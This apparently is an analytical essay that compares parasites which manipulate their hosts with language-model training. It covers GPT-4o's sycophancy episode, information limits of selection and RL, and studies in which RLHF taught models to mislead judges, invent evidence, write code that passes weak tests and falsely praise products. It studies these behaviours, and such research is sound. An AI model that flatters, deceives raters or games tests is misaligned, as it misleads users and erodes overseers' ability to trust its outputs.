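Sycophancy in chatbots is a tendency to please the user at the expense of an honest or useful answer. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. A Georgetown Law *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as ones that may "exploit quirks in the human evaluators" instead of improving their answers, which closely matches this report's definition of unintended manipulation.

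OpenAI published two explanations. The shorter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that OpenAI combines several reward signals during RL, for example for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

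A small change in the weight of each signal can have a large effect. Suppose a flattering reply scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the primary signal but 2 points higher on the thumbs signal. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the flattering reply scores 0.1 lower overall. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it scores 0.2 higher. Under the formula in the first section, with β at 0.1, training to the optimum would multiply the odds of a flattering reply by about 0.37 in the first case and 7.4 in the second, so moving a tenth of the weight changes the odds about twentyfold. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how changes that each looked beneficial could, in OpenAI's words, tip "the scales on sycophancy when combined".

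OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment. Neither account includes a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the thumbs signal, so nobody outside the company can tell how much that signal contributed.

Like the tapeworm experiment, the GPT-4o episode shows a trait growing stronger. If the primary signal had been holding sycophancy in check, the tendency was already there, and OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time. A language model does not need the equivalent of a mutation before it can flatter anyone, because pretraining text is full of flattery. For tactics that people already use, training can therefore skip what is probably the slowest stage for a parasite. A tactic that no person has ever used would have to appear among the model's own attempts, and the GPT-4o episode offers no evidence on how long that takes.

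Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared test questions, looked good. In A/B tests, which give the new version to a small group of users and compare their reactions with other users', people seemed to like the update. Some of the expert testers who tried the model by hand said that its behaviour felt slightly off, though others were more concerned about tone and style. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on the evaluations and A/B tests, despite the testers' unease, and later called that decision wrong.

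The company completed the release on Friday 25 April and watched early use over the weekend. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The withdrawal was complete about five days after the release began.

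Five days is a short time for a company, but ChatGPT can have a very large number of conversations in that time. It had 500 million weekly users, so even if each used it on only one day a week, about 70 million people would have used it on an average day. If the updated model had served all of them from Friday to Monday, it would have reached roughly 280 million people. The true figure could be lower, since some conversations may have gone to other models. A tapeworm, by contrast, affects one copepod at a time, so a change in one worm cannot reach many hosts until its descendants infect them.

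### Resistance, wariness and retraining

A copepod lineage becomes resistant because susceptible copepods leave fewer offspring. People can become wary within their own lifetimes, and a developer can change the model itself:

| Response | What has to happen first | Likely speed | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved resistance | Hosts without it leave fewer offspring | Generations, possibly hundreds | Descendants of resistant hosts |
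| A person's wariness | The person notices the manipulation or hears a warning | Minutes to years | That person and anyone they warn |
| New system prompt | The developer notices | Hours | All users, if the instructions work |
| Return to an earlier version | The developer notices and has kept the earlier version | About a day for GPT-4o | All users |
| Retraining with different rewards | The developer notices and finds the cause | Probably weeks or longer | All users of the new version |

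Wariness can spread among people far faster than a resistance gene can spread among hosts. Someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice can tell friends or write about it, while a copepod that a fish has eaten cannot warn other copepods. But people first have to connect the advice with the outcome, and a user whose business fails after a chatbot praised the plan may blame the market. People who enjoy flattery may also not want to resist it.

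The resistant copepods also suggest how wariness could go wrong. They became less active in general instead of evolving a defence against the worm, which may leave them worse off when they carry no worm. Similarly, a user could learn to distrust everything a chatbot says, which would weaken the effect of flattery but also of a correct warning about a medicine. Resisting only the manipulation is harder than general distrust because a person has to recognise which statements are meant to exploit them.

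When a developer restores an older model, even people who never noticed a problem are protected. Natural selection cannot return to an earlier generation in this way, although Hafer-Hahmann's refrigerated eggs let her return to the same unselected worms. But restoring the old version does not fix the cause. The earlier GPT-4o was more balanced, but OpenAI still had to decide how much weight to give users' clicks in the next update. It said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, and add tests for sycophancy. These measures would change the conditions under which later models learn, and their effect depends on whether they detect what the old ones missed.

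### Does fast correction make up for fast learning?

The speed of training may matter less than it seems, because developers can correct a model in days while hosts may need hundreds of generations to evolve resistance. The GPT-4o episode partly supports this. The trait appeared in one update, and OpenAI recognised it within three days of starting the release and withdrew the model within five. GPT-4o had received five major updates in less than a year, about one every ten weeks, so correction took much less time than the usual gap between versions.

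Developers only correct manipulation that they notice. Suppose each of five updates a year introduces one manipulative habit. Four are obvious, and the developer removes each after five days, but the fifth is subtle and lasts 300 days. Over the year, users face 320 habit-days of manipulation, 300 of them from the subtle habit. Removing each obvious habit in one day instead of five would cut the total by 16 habit-days, while finding the subtle one a month sooner would cut it by about 30.

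Nobody knows how many real habits are of the subtle kind, because the known cases are the ones that somebody noticed. Estimates of how common manipulation is among parasites have the same problem when they rely on published cases. The April update was extreme enough for OpenAI to recognise the problem in a weekend, yet it had passed every formal check the company made before release. A milder shift towards agreement might have passed the same checks and then drawn too few complaints to stand out. Manipulation that affects only some people would be even harder to see in average ratings, and experiments on simulated users suggest that models can learn to single out vulnerable users.

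Correction can also leave the underlying incentive in place. If a developer penalizes only the flattery that its tests detect and continues to reward approval, training will still favour whatever wins approval without triggering the tests. Even a carefully designed score can select for a different trait from the one intended. Hafer-Hahmann tried to select copepods for resistance but mostly got a difference in general activity. Similarly, a developer that trained a model for a low sycophancy score might get one that praises users less but still tells them what they want to hear.

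The number of days until withdrawal is therefore a poor measure of how well correction works, because it leaves out manipulation that nobody has found. The time between the release of a model with a manipulative habit and the habit's discovery would be more useful, if it included habits found long afterwards. Developers could estimate this for language models by running each new test on the old versions they have kept. If a test for sycophancy showed that a habit had started four versions earlier, the developer would know roughly how long its previous tests had missed it.

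## Selection bandwidth: how much information each round of selection carries

Selection bandwidth is the most information, in bits, that one generation or one episode can pass on about which variants succeed. A training update and a worm's generation may differ greatly in bandwidth, so comparing only the number of rounds of selection can mislead.

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, such as whether a fair coin landed heads. Learning that an event of probability p has happened gives log2(1/p) bits, where log2(x) is how many times 1 must be doubled to reach x. Identifying one egg among 1,000 gives about 10 bits, because halving 1,000 ten times leaves about one.

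### How much a generation can pass on

Suppose each worm lays 1,000 eggs and, on average, one survives to breed. If chance alone decided which one, any egg could produce a breeder. If genes decided everything, the breeders would all come from the best thousandth of the eggs, and selection would narrow the possible parents by a factor of 1,000, or about 10 bits. When a fraction p breeds, the figure is log2(1/p) bits, so even a million eggs per survivor would raise it only to about 20.

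Selection in real worms must carry far less information than this, because most deaths do not depend on genes. A tapeworm egg that no copepod swallows dies whatever its genes. If accidents killed 998 of the 1,000 eggs and genes determined only which of the last two survived, selection would carry 1 bit instead of 10.

A formula in the work of Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, covers the cases in between:

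C = Σ x_g · w_g · log2(w_g)

Here x_g is the share of the population with genotype g, and w_g is that genotype's relative fitness, its average number of offspring divided by the population average. The sum runs over all genotypes. If a fraction p of the population breeds equally and the rest leave no offspring, w is 1/p for the breeders and C is log2(1/p).

The number is much smaller for the pillbug's worm. Suppose half the worms had a trait that led starlings to eat 71% of their hosts, while starlings ate only 44% of the other worms' hosts. The relative fitnesses would be 1.23 and 0.77, and C would be 0.04 bits. If only 1% of worms had the trait, C would be about 0.002 bits. This advantage could spread the trait from 1% of worms to half in about ten generations, even though each round of selection would carry very little information per worm.

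Biologists have measured evolution in bits since the 1960s. In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, Kimura (1961) defined genetic information as the negative logarithm of the probability that the same result would arise by chance. He found that it accumulates in proportion to the substitutional load, the fitness a population loses while a better version of a gene replaces an older one. His value for this load, 0.199 on a natural-logarithm scale, corresponds to about 0.29 bits per generation. He estimated that the ancestors of today's higher animals had accumulated around 100 million bits since the start of the Cambrian period 500 million years ago, or about a fifth of a bit per year.

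In 1995 R. P. Worden derived a similar speed limit and put the usual rate at a small fraction of a bit per generation. A post on the AI Alignment Forum, *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*, illustrates the argument with two parents who have 16 children, of whom two survive. Since one in eight survives, selection passes on at most 3 bits, and this limit applies to the whole species, however many couples there are. But the post notes that the argument seems to conflict with a computer simulation.

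Sexual reproduction is one way for a population to exceed the limit, because recombination shuffles the genes of two parents and can bring useful variants from different families together in one offspring. *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* credits David MacKay with showing that selection gathers information faster with recombination than without it. In MacKay's model, from a 2003 textbook, a population that relies on mutation alone gains up to about 1 bit per generation. With recombination, the gain can be on the order of the square root of the genome's size, which would be 1,000 bits for a genome of a million sites. The model assumes that each gene adds to fitness independently, but real genes often interact, so real gains are probably smaller.

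Hledík and colleagues proved a limit that does not depend on this assumption. One generation can add at most k × N × C bits, where N is the population size and k is 1 for asexual reproduction, or 2 if selection acts on both parents. The limit scales with N because every breeding animal is a separate draw from the population. If selection is so strong that only carriers of one gene copy can breed, all the draws give the same result. In a population of 100, that copy takes over in one generation, which adds log2(100), or 6.6 bits, at a C of 6.6. Under weak selection the draws share less information, and a population of 100 can gain up to 100 bits for each bit of C.

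Weak selection on many genes can therefore accumulate a lot of information. In one of their simulations, 40 individuals each had 1,000 genes, and the better version of each gene raised fitness by 1%. Selection maintained only about 0.09 bits per gene, a bias that would be hard to see in any single gene, but the genes together held 88 bits. They also calculate that a sexual population of 10,000 with a C of 0.03 could add 600 bits per generation. At that rate, a million generations would be enough to specify a tenth of the human genome. They doubt that this happened, because some selection was probably strong and later selection may have reversed earlier gains.

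log2(1/p) is a good upper limit on the information each round of selection carries when selection is strong and acts on few genes, but the proven limit for a large population under weak selection is much higher. If a worm's effect on its host depended on many genes, each with a small influence, that effect could evolve faster than the early limits allowed.

### One score per episode

RL with automatic checks often uses a plain pass or fail as its score. If the model passes with probability q, one score carries on average

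H(q) = −q · log2(q) − (1 − q) · log2(1 − q) bits.

A pass/fail result carries at most 1 bit of information, which it reaches when the probability of passing, q, is one half. A model that passes once in 100 attempts gets only 0.08 bits per episode, and one that passes once in 1,000 attempts gets 0.01. A model that almost always passes gets equally little, because its results are just as predictable.

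Pretraining provides a signal at every token, the word or fragment of a word that a model predicts in one step. Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares pretraining with reinforcement learning (RL). A model that chooses among roughly 100,000 tokens can learn at most about 16 bits from seeing the right one. This falls to about 11 bits if the model knows how common each token is, and to perhaps 3 once it predicts text well. Ord checked the last figure against GPT-4, which he estimates has about a trillion weights and saw about ten trillion tokens. At around 30 bits per weight, it could store about 3 bits for each token it saw.

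RL that trains a model to reason produces a long chain of text for each single score. Ord took 10,000 tokens as a reasonable length for such a chain in early reasoning models, which gives less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. For long tasks that a model does independently, such as writing software, he guessed a million tokens, so training on them would yield about a millionth as much information per unit of computing as pretraining.

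These figures are all upper limits. A model may fail to learn what the signal contains, and Ord notes that much internet text is of little value for training a useful model. If developers award partial credit, a score stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, but Ord doubts that a model would extract more than a few useful ones.

Approval training on ordinary chat replies is less wasteful. A yes-or-no score on a 500-token reply gives 1 bit, while pretraining on the same amount of text would give about 1,500. A reward model returns a number, which can carry more than 1 bit per reply.

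However, the reward model cannot pass on more information about the raters than their choices gave it. Each choice between two replies gives at most 1 bit, so 50,000 choices give at most 50,000 bits about what these raters like. Scoring a million episodes with the reward model does not add any. The model may contain more information about people in general, because developers usually build it from a pretrained language model.

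The reward model can still learn small biases in the raters. In the earlier example, raters preferred a confident answer to an equally good cautious one 60% of the time. One such choice gives on average only 0.03 bits of evidence that the preference exists, but 1,000 choices give 29 bits, which favours a real bias over chance by about 500 million to one. The reward model could therefore learn dozens of biases of this size from 50,000 choices, if enough of the choices involved each one.

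*LoRA Without Regret*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, offers some evidence of how little information RL needs. It tested low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added weights instead. The researchers used RL to train an 8-billion-weight model on about 10,000 math problems, with 32 attempts at each. At 1 bit per attempt, the whole run could supply at most 320,000 bits. The smallest version of LoRA added about 3 million trainable weights, nearly ten times the number of bits, and learned as well as training that adjusted every weight.

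The result fits the idea that RL passes on few bits, but it does not measure how many the model learned. Three million numbers can store far more than 320,000 bits, so the experiment would probably have turned out the same if each attempt had carried 5 bits. The researchers also predict that a small LoRA could reproduce the result of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model whose RL run had 5.3 million episodes and so provided at most 5.3 million bits, at one bit per episode. All of these runs rewarded correct answers to automatically checked problems, which is a less noisy signal than human approval.

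### A parasite lineage and a training run side by side

The comparison of totals assumes a worm lineage with two generations a year that has lived in the same kinds of host for 10 million years, or 20 million generations. The RLHF run has 1,000 updates of ten minutes each, as before, and the developer is assumed to score 1,000 episodes per update at 1 bit each. The pretraining row uses Ord's estimates for GPT-4 and an assumed training time of 100 days.

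| Process | Bits per round | Total bits | Bits per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm lineage at Kimura's rate | 0.29 | 5.8 million | 0.0016 |
| Worm lineage, one egg in 1,000 breeds and only genes matter | 10 | 200 million | 0.05 |
| Worm lineage at the limit of Hledík and colleagues (N = 10,000, C = 0.03, two parents) | 600 | 12 billion | 3.3 |
| RLHF run | 1,000 | 1 million | 144,000 |
| Pretraining | 3 per token | 30 trillion | 300 billion |

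The RLHF run receives between about 44,000 and 90 million times as much information per day as the worm lineage, but less in total, by a factor of 6 in the first row and 12,000 in the third. At Kimura's rate, the worms would need 3.4 million generations, about 1.7 million years, to receive as many bits as the run receives in a week.

The row with 600 bits per generation is the fairest match to the RLHF row in one respect, because it counts every breeding worm as a separate draw, just as the RLHF row counts every episode. But it's the least realistic, because its total of 12 billion bits is twice what a genome the size of the human one could hold.

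The worm's totals cover everything that selection has shaped, including how it feeds, survives in a gut and makes eggs. If 1% of the 5.8 million bits concerned the host's behaviour, that would be 58,000 bits, far fewer than the RLHF run supplies. The run's bits also cover many things, such as accuracy, tone and length. If its reward model learned from only 50,000 choices, the run would have 50,000 bits about raters, which the worm lineage would collect at Kimura's rate in about 86,000 years. Either process could therefore receive more bits about influence, depending on how much of each total is about influence.

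Mutation keeps damaging useful genes, so selection has to keep removing the damaged versions just to preserve what a lineage already has. In the calculations of Hledík and colleagues, even a population that has stopped improving needs this selection in every generation. Much of the selection over the lineage's 20 million generations may have gone to this maintenance. A finished model's weights do not decay, although further training can overwrite what they contain.

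### Why a few bits can be enough

Even with so little information, approval training can produce more than crude influence, because the number of bits required depends on how far the model already is from the behaviour. Suppose a pretrained model uses some flattering tactic in one reply out of 1,000. Getting it to use that tactic every time takes log2(1,000), or about 10 bits. Raising the rate to half of all replies takes about 4 bits, by the same kind of formula as for C, and raising it to 90% takes about 8.5.

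To raise a tactic's frequency from 1 in 1,000 replies to 1 in 2, training has to multiply its odds by 999. With β at 0.1, this happens at the optimum if replies with the tactic earn 0.69 more reward. Raters would only have to prefer those replies two times out of three to produce that difference. A million episodes could supply far more than 10 bits of information, so even an inefficient run could reach this point.

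Pretraining text includes arguments, sales talk, love letters, apologies and advice. To predict this text well, a model has to represent, in some form, how a worried or proud person writes and how others reply. RL therefore does not have to build this knowledge from scores. It only has to make some of the replies the model can already produce more common, which is a much smaller change than learning to write them.

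Pretraining and RL also provide different kinds of information. Most of the bits in pretraining concern details that have little to do with pleasing a reader, such as which of two synonyms an author chose. An RL score depends only on how well the whole reply did, so its one bit bears directly on the rewarded behaviour, whatever the score really measures. This could explain why RL can sharply change a pretrained model's performance within a few hundred updates, while pretraining takes trillions of tokens. Earlier RL systems that learned video games from scratch needed enormous amounts of play because they had to learn everything from their scores.

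Hafer-Hahmann's breeding experiment on tapeworms may also have needed few bits. If she had kept half the worms in each of the three generations, selection would have passed on at most 1 bit per generation by the log2(1/p) rule, or 3 bits in all. A worm lineage and a language model can each adjust an existing tendency with few bits, but the model has much more to start with. A worm has its inherited chemistry and some variation in its effect on the host, while the model has a large collection of writing by the species it will later talk to.

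When two kinds of reply would earn equally high scores, the one the model already produces more often stays more common after training. Suppose the model flatters in 1 reply out of 20 and checks the user's facts thoroughly in 1 out of 1,000. If raters reward both equally, training multiplies the probability of both by the same factor, and flattery stays 50 times as common as checking. With β at 0.1, raters would have to prefer the thorough reply 60% of the time for the two to become equally common. A model may therefore still flatter more often than it checks facts, even if raters slightly prefer thorough answers, because flattery was more common before training.

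A tactic that the model almost never produces is hard to learn, even if selecting it would take few bits. If a tactic appears in one reply out of a billion, picking it out takes only about 30 bits in theory. But a run of a million episodes has a 0.1% chance of producing it even once, and training can't reinforce a reply that the model never produces. The tactic can still arise if each step toward it raises the score. Suppose it has three steps, each of which appears in one reply out of 1,000 once the model has learned the step before. Training can then make each step common in turn, much as natural selection can build a complex effect on a host from small improvements. If only the complete tactic raises the score, RL is very unlikely to find it.

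In his Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay, Ord gives another reason to expect limits. He suggests that RL teaches a narrow task in depth and does little for tasks the developer did not train on. This is a hypothesis about abilities, but it might also hold for influence. If so, a tactic that won approval in conversations about business plans might not spread to other topics. But flattery and a confident tone fit almost any conversation, so even narrow training could affect many replies.

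### Is the repertoire really there?

The argument depends on how often a model produces manipulative replies before anyone trains it on approval. That rate is likely above zero because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, pretraining text contains manipulation. The GPT-4o episode suggests that the rate for flattery was well above zero, but neither provides an exact rate.

Tests of persuasion cannot settle this on their own. They usually ask people for their opinion before and after they talk to a model. A large shift would show that the model can influence people, which supports the premise that pretraining gives it knowledge of them. But good evidence and honest reasons shift opinions too. A researcher would also have to check whether the shift survives when people learn how the model tried to influence them, and whether it depended on claims that turned out to be false. A model could be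 very persuasive with little manipulation, or use manipulative tactics so clumsily that it persuades few people.

A more direct test would give the same prompts to the pretrained, fine-tuned and approval-trained versions of one model and count the manipulative replies from each. The judges would not know which version wrote which reply. If manipulative replies rose from 1 in 200 to 1 in 4 during approval training, the change would be about 1.1 bits per reply. A second version, trained for just as long on automatic checks, would show how much of the increase came from approval.

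The starting rate probably varies a great deal between conversations. A user who asks for the date of an event gives the model little opportunity to flatter, while one who shares a first novel invites it. If a pretrained model overpraises one such novel in five, making this the norm takes only 2.3 bits, compared with 10 for a tactic that appears once in 1,000 replies. An average over all prompts would hide this difference, so researchers would learn more from measuring the starting rate for each kind of request. Where that rate is already high, the fewest bits are needed for manipulation to become the norm.

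## Feedback: what the signal measures and what it can correct

If a model already flatters occasionally, a few bits of feedback can make flattery the norm or make it rare, depending on what the score measures. Counting bits leaves out what the score measures, how it changes behaviour, and how long after the behaviour it arrives.

### Blind mutation and a calculated direction

A mutation in a worm's genes arises whether or not it helps the worm, and selection acts only afterwards. In RL the developer's software calculates from each scored reply which way to move every weight. The basic rule, called the policy gradient, is

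new weights = old weights + η × (r − b) × ∇ log P(reply).

Here r is the reply's score, b is the average score the model has been getting, and η sets the size of the step. For each weight, the last term gives how fast the logarithm of the reply's probability rises as that weight increases. The update therefore moves the weights in the direction that makes the reply more probable if it scored above average, and in the opposite direction if it scored below.

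Suppose a model has only two weights, f and g. It gives a flattering reply with probability e^f / (e^f + e^g) and a frank one otherwise, and it currently flatters 20% of the time. Flattery scores 1 and frankness 0, so the average score is 0.2, and the learning rate η is 0.5. If the model flatters, f rises by 0.32, g falls by 0.32, and the probability of flattery goes from 20% to 32%. If it is frank, the below-average score raises f by 0.02 and lowers g by 0.02, so flattery still becomes slightly more common, at 20.6%. A random change to f and g would make flattery rarer about half the time, and selection would have to weed out the variants that flatter less.

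The advantage of a calculated direction grows with the number of weights. In a model with 8 billion weights, a random step typically moves only about 1/90,000 as far in the most useful direction as a calculated step of the same length, because nearly all of its movement is in directions that don't affect the score. The gap is probably much smaller for a worm if only a few of its genes affect the host.

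The formula does not describe the rater. If a reply is both correct and flattering, a high score makes the whole reply more probable, including the flattery. Training can separate the two only by comparing many replies in which one occurs without the other. Similarly, a useless gene variant can spread because it sits next to a useful one on the same chromosome. Sparse scores slow the separation but do not rule it out. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* that an algorithm can learn from a single yes-or-no verdict per episode if the verdicts follow a certain statistical pattern.

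The contrast with mutation is also not sharp. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) analyses a training method that never calculates a direction. The method changes every weight of one network by a small random amount and keeps the change if the network's error does not rise. If the error rises, it keeps the change with probability e^(−k × rise), where k sets how strict the test is, and otherwise undoes it. The paper proves that as the random changes shrink, the weights move as they would under gradient descent, the standard method that calculates a direction, with random noise added. The step size is kσ²/2, where σ is the standard deviation of the changes.

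If k is 10, σ is 0.01, and the error falls by 1 for each unit a weight rises, each round moves the weight 0.0005 in the useful direction on average. The random movement in each round is about 0.01, or 20 times as large. But useful movement grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while random movement grows only in proportion to its square root. Both reach 0.2 after 400 rounds, and from then on the useful movement is larger, so the kept changes add up to a move in the useful direction even though each change is made blindly.

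This result covers only a single network in which each change is either kept or undone. Whitelam and colleagues note that it does not extend to methods in which a population of networks exchange information or the structure of the network changes, and those methods are closer to biology. The result still suggests that blindness mainly makes the process slower. Where influence over a host raises a worm's fitness, or influence over a rater raises a model's score, both processes will tend to produce more influence, and training will do so in far fewer attempts.

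### An outcome in the world and a verdict by a person

Transmission requires a starling to eat the pillbug, and the worm cannot breed without it, however strongly it affects the pillbug. A model trained on human approval is judged by the person it may be influencing, so that influence could itself raise the approval it receives.

As a result, the model is rewarded for influence sooner than the worm is. The worm's effect on the pillbug helps the worm only if a starling then eats the pillbug, whereas the model gets its score as soon as it pleases its rater. Feedback gaming, in which a model gets a high score by influencing the judge instead of doing the task better, has no close equivalent in the pillbug.

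Hosts can evolve resistance to a parasite without noticing it, but raters can mark down only the faults they notice. Training on their approval therefore corrects clumsy manipulation but rewards manipulation that succeeds. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that, even without deception, preference data can reinforce agreement with the user if it gives too much weight to being supportive or confident.

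Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured the gap between human approval and correctness in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They used two tasks with known right answers. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. They fine-tuned a model for each task, then compared it before and after ordinary RLHF.

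The study used three rewards, none of them designed to encourage deception. For the questions, one reward model learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and another learned from ChatbotArena, a website where visitors compare the replies of two models. There were too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so the third reward was based on observing how people check code. People wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program, so a program earned 1 if it passed the two simplest tests in the collection and 0 otherwise. This score matched human verdicts nearly as well as two people's verdicts matched each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

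The judges were 35 freelancers with experience in reading and question-answering, and 10 students who knew Python. They had three minutes for each question and ten minutes for each program, and they could run the programs. They earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model they were judging. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that judges accepted, before and after |
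|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from ChatbotArena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, reward from two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three runs while correctness barely changed. In the first row, judges did worse than chance after RLHF. The last column covers only questions that both versions got wrong, so a different mix of questions cannot explain the increase. Judges used the full three minutes on the questions and slightly longer than before on the programs, so reduced effort does not explain it either.

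After training, the model was better at defending wrong answers. It had invented evidence before training too, but judges found its later inventions more convincing, and its later arguments contradicted themselves less often. The model trained on programming wrote tangled, hard-to-read code, and its faulty programs passed all the tests that judges thought of. It had never seen those tests, but it had trained on two simple ones, and people tend to write simple tests.

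The time limit probably contributed a great deal. Most people would need around a quarter of an hour to read the passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, so judges with three minutes had to rely on the model's argument. Wen and colleagues took the limit from earlier studies, and they warn that real feedback often comes from untrained people who may spend only a minute on it. It is also unclear whether the model could see the passage. The paper's summary of its training data lists the question and the answer options as input, but not the passage. If the model had no passage, it could hardly become more accurate, and inventing evidence was almost its only way to score higher. However, the published examples include arguments that quote the passage, so the summary may have left it out.

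The programming run raises a different problem for the distinction between tests and approval, because no person's opinion entered the reward but the result still misled people. A weak test can miss the same errors as a hurried person, so a model that learns to pass the test may also end up fooling the person. This is a borderline case under the definition used for unintended manipulation, since training reinforced exploiting a weakness in the tests that people happened to share.

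### Ratings before and after the outcome is known

Later, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) looked at what happens when people learn how a model's advice turned out. It uses an imaginary shop in which a chatbot sees each product's features but the customer does not. A customer who needs a television with 8K resolution, for example, asks the chatbot about it and then buys or leaves. Leaving scores 0, and buying something unsuitable scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, which is at most 1.

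One model trained on ratings that customers gave right after the conversation, and another on ratings they gave after seeing simulated results of the purchase. A larger language model played the customers during training, so no human customer influenced either model. Under immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while real benefit fell below zero, and the model learned to claim that products met requirements they did not meet. When customers saw the simulated results before rating, satisfaction and benefit both rose.

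The researchers then tried both kinds of model on 200 people, who rated the service on a scale of 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement:

| Model trained on | Rating before | Rating after | Real benefit | Share who regretted buying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after the simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

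The immediate ratings of the two models were practically the same, so a developer who saw only those would have no reason to prefer the model that left far fewer customers with regrets. The study used only ten shopping scenarios and prepared replies, so the sizes of these gaps may not carry over to open conversation. Advice about leaving a partner or a job also has no result as simple to reveal as whether a television has 8K resolution.

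Liang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the source of the outcome. A person who rates immediately has to predict how the purchase will go, and the chatbot can influence that prediction. A simulator that has not seen the chatbot's sales talk cannot be influenced by it, though it can make its own mistakes. In this respect the method makes approval more like transmission, although a person still gives the verdict.

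### Conversations in which people give up their judgement

Both experiments used narrow tasks that researchers had set up. To study ordinary use, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, had language models classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week of December 2025. Claude.ai is the chatbot service of the AI company Anthropic, which employed the lead author and one other author, so the company was studying its own product.

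They looked for what they call disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation might lead someone to false beliefs, replace their own moral judgement, or hand the chatbot decisions that ought to express their values. This is broader than manipulation, because it includes cases where people ask the chatbot to decide for them.

Severe cases of the first kind, such as confirming a delusion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer. If there are 100 million conversations a day, as the researchers assumed, that would be about 76,000 a day. Moderate and severe cases together appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use.

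Flattering validation was the most common way a conversation could distort someone's beliefs, and outright fabrication was rare. Typically a user suspected that relatives or officials were conspiring, asked whether this was crazy, got emphatic confirmation, and came back with a larger theory. The user therefore supplied much of the belief, unlike a passive pillbug that a worm pushes onto dry ground. But a model that confirms such a theory because raters like agreement is still exploiting a weakness in judgement.

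The researchers also sampled more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a thumbs-up more often than average, and this held across subjects. The share of such conversations grew over the year, most sharply around June 2025. The researchers could not separate the effect of new models from changes in who gave ratings and how freely users talked about their troubles.

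Among conversations with signs that harm had already happened, those in which a user had adopted a false belief still scored above average. Those in which a user had acted on the chatbot's judgement and apparently come to regret it, for example after sending a message the chatbot had written, scored well below average. People gave low ratings to harm they had recognised, but a person with a false belief does not usually know that it is false. The thumbs signal therefore rewarded the conversations that most needed correcting.

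This does not prove that the chatbot caused the higher ratings by distorting anyone's judgement. Each thumbs-up or thumbs-down applied to a whole conversation, users chose whether to rate, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a franker reply. Sharma and colleagues also consider the possibility that some people want to defer to someone. That would explain the higher ratings without any manipulation, but it would not make them a better guide to what helps people.

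The researchers then tested whether a reward model of the kind used in training would favour disempowering replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited such replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to choose the best. Choosing from more replies left the share of disempowering ones roughly unchanged. The reward model did better than raw thumbs data would suggest, but it did not correct the behaviour. Raw thumbs data and a carefully built reward model therefore pose different risks, and OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o came after it added thumbs data.

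### A single reply and a whole life

Selection acts on everything a parasite does until it has finished breeding. A tapeworm's success depends only on the eggs it eventually produces, so it can benefit from keeping its copepod host inactive at first and letting activity rise later. If selection depended only on whether a fish ate the copepod in the first week, a worm that exposed its host immediately would do best, even though in nature it would die in the fish.

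Most RLHF scores one reply or at most one conversation. The difference shows in what RL maximizes, which for a series of steps is

total = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0 only the present reward matters.

A hypothetical habit slowly makes a user dependent by undermining their confidence in their own decisions. It lowers approval by 0.2 in the first conversation, because the user finds it slightly unpleasant, then raises approval by 0.1 in each of the next 20. With a discount factor of γ = 0, the habit's discounted total is −0.2, and training removes it. At γ = 0.5 the total is about −0.1. At γ = 0.9 it is about +0.59, and training reinforces the habit. Scoring each reply separately (γ = 0) therefore discourages manipulation that raises approval only later, but the choice of γ does not affect flattery, which raises approval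 immediately.

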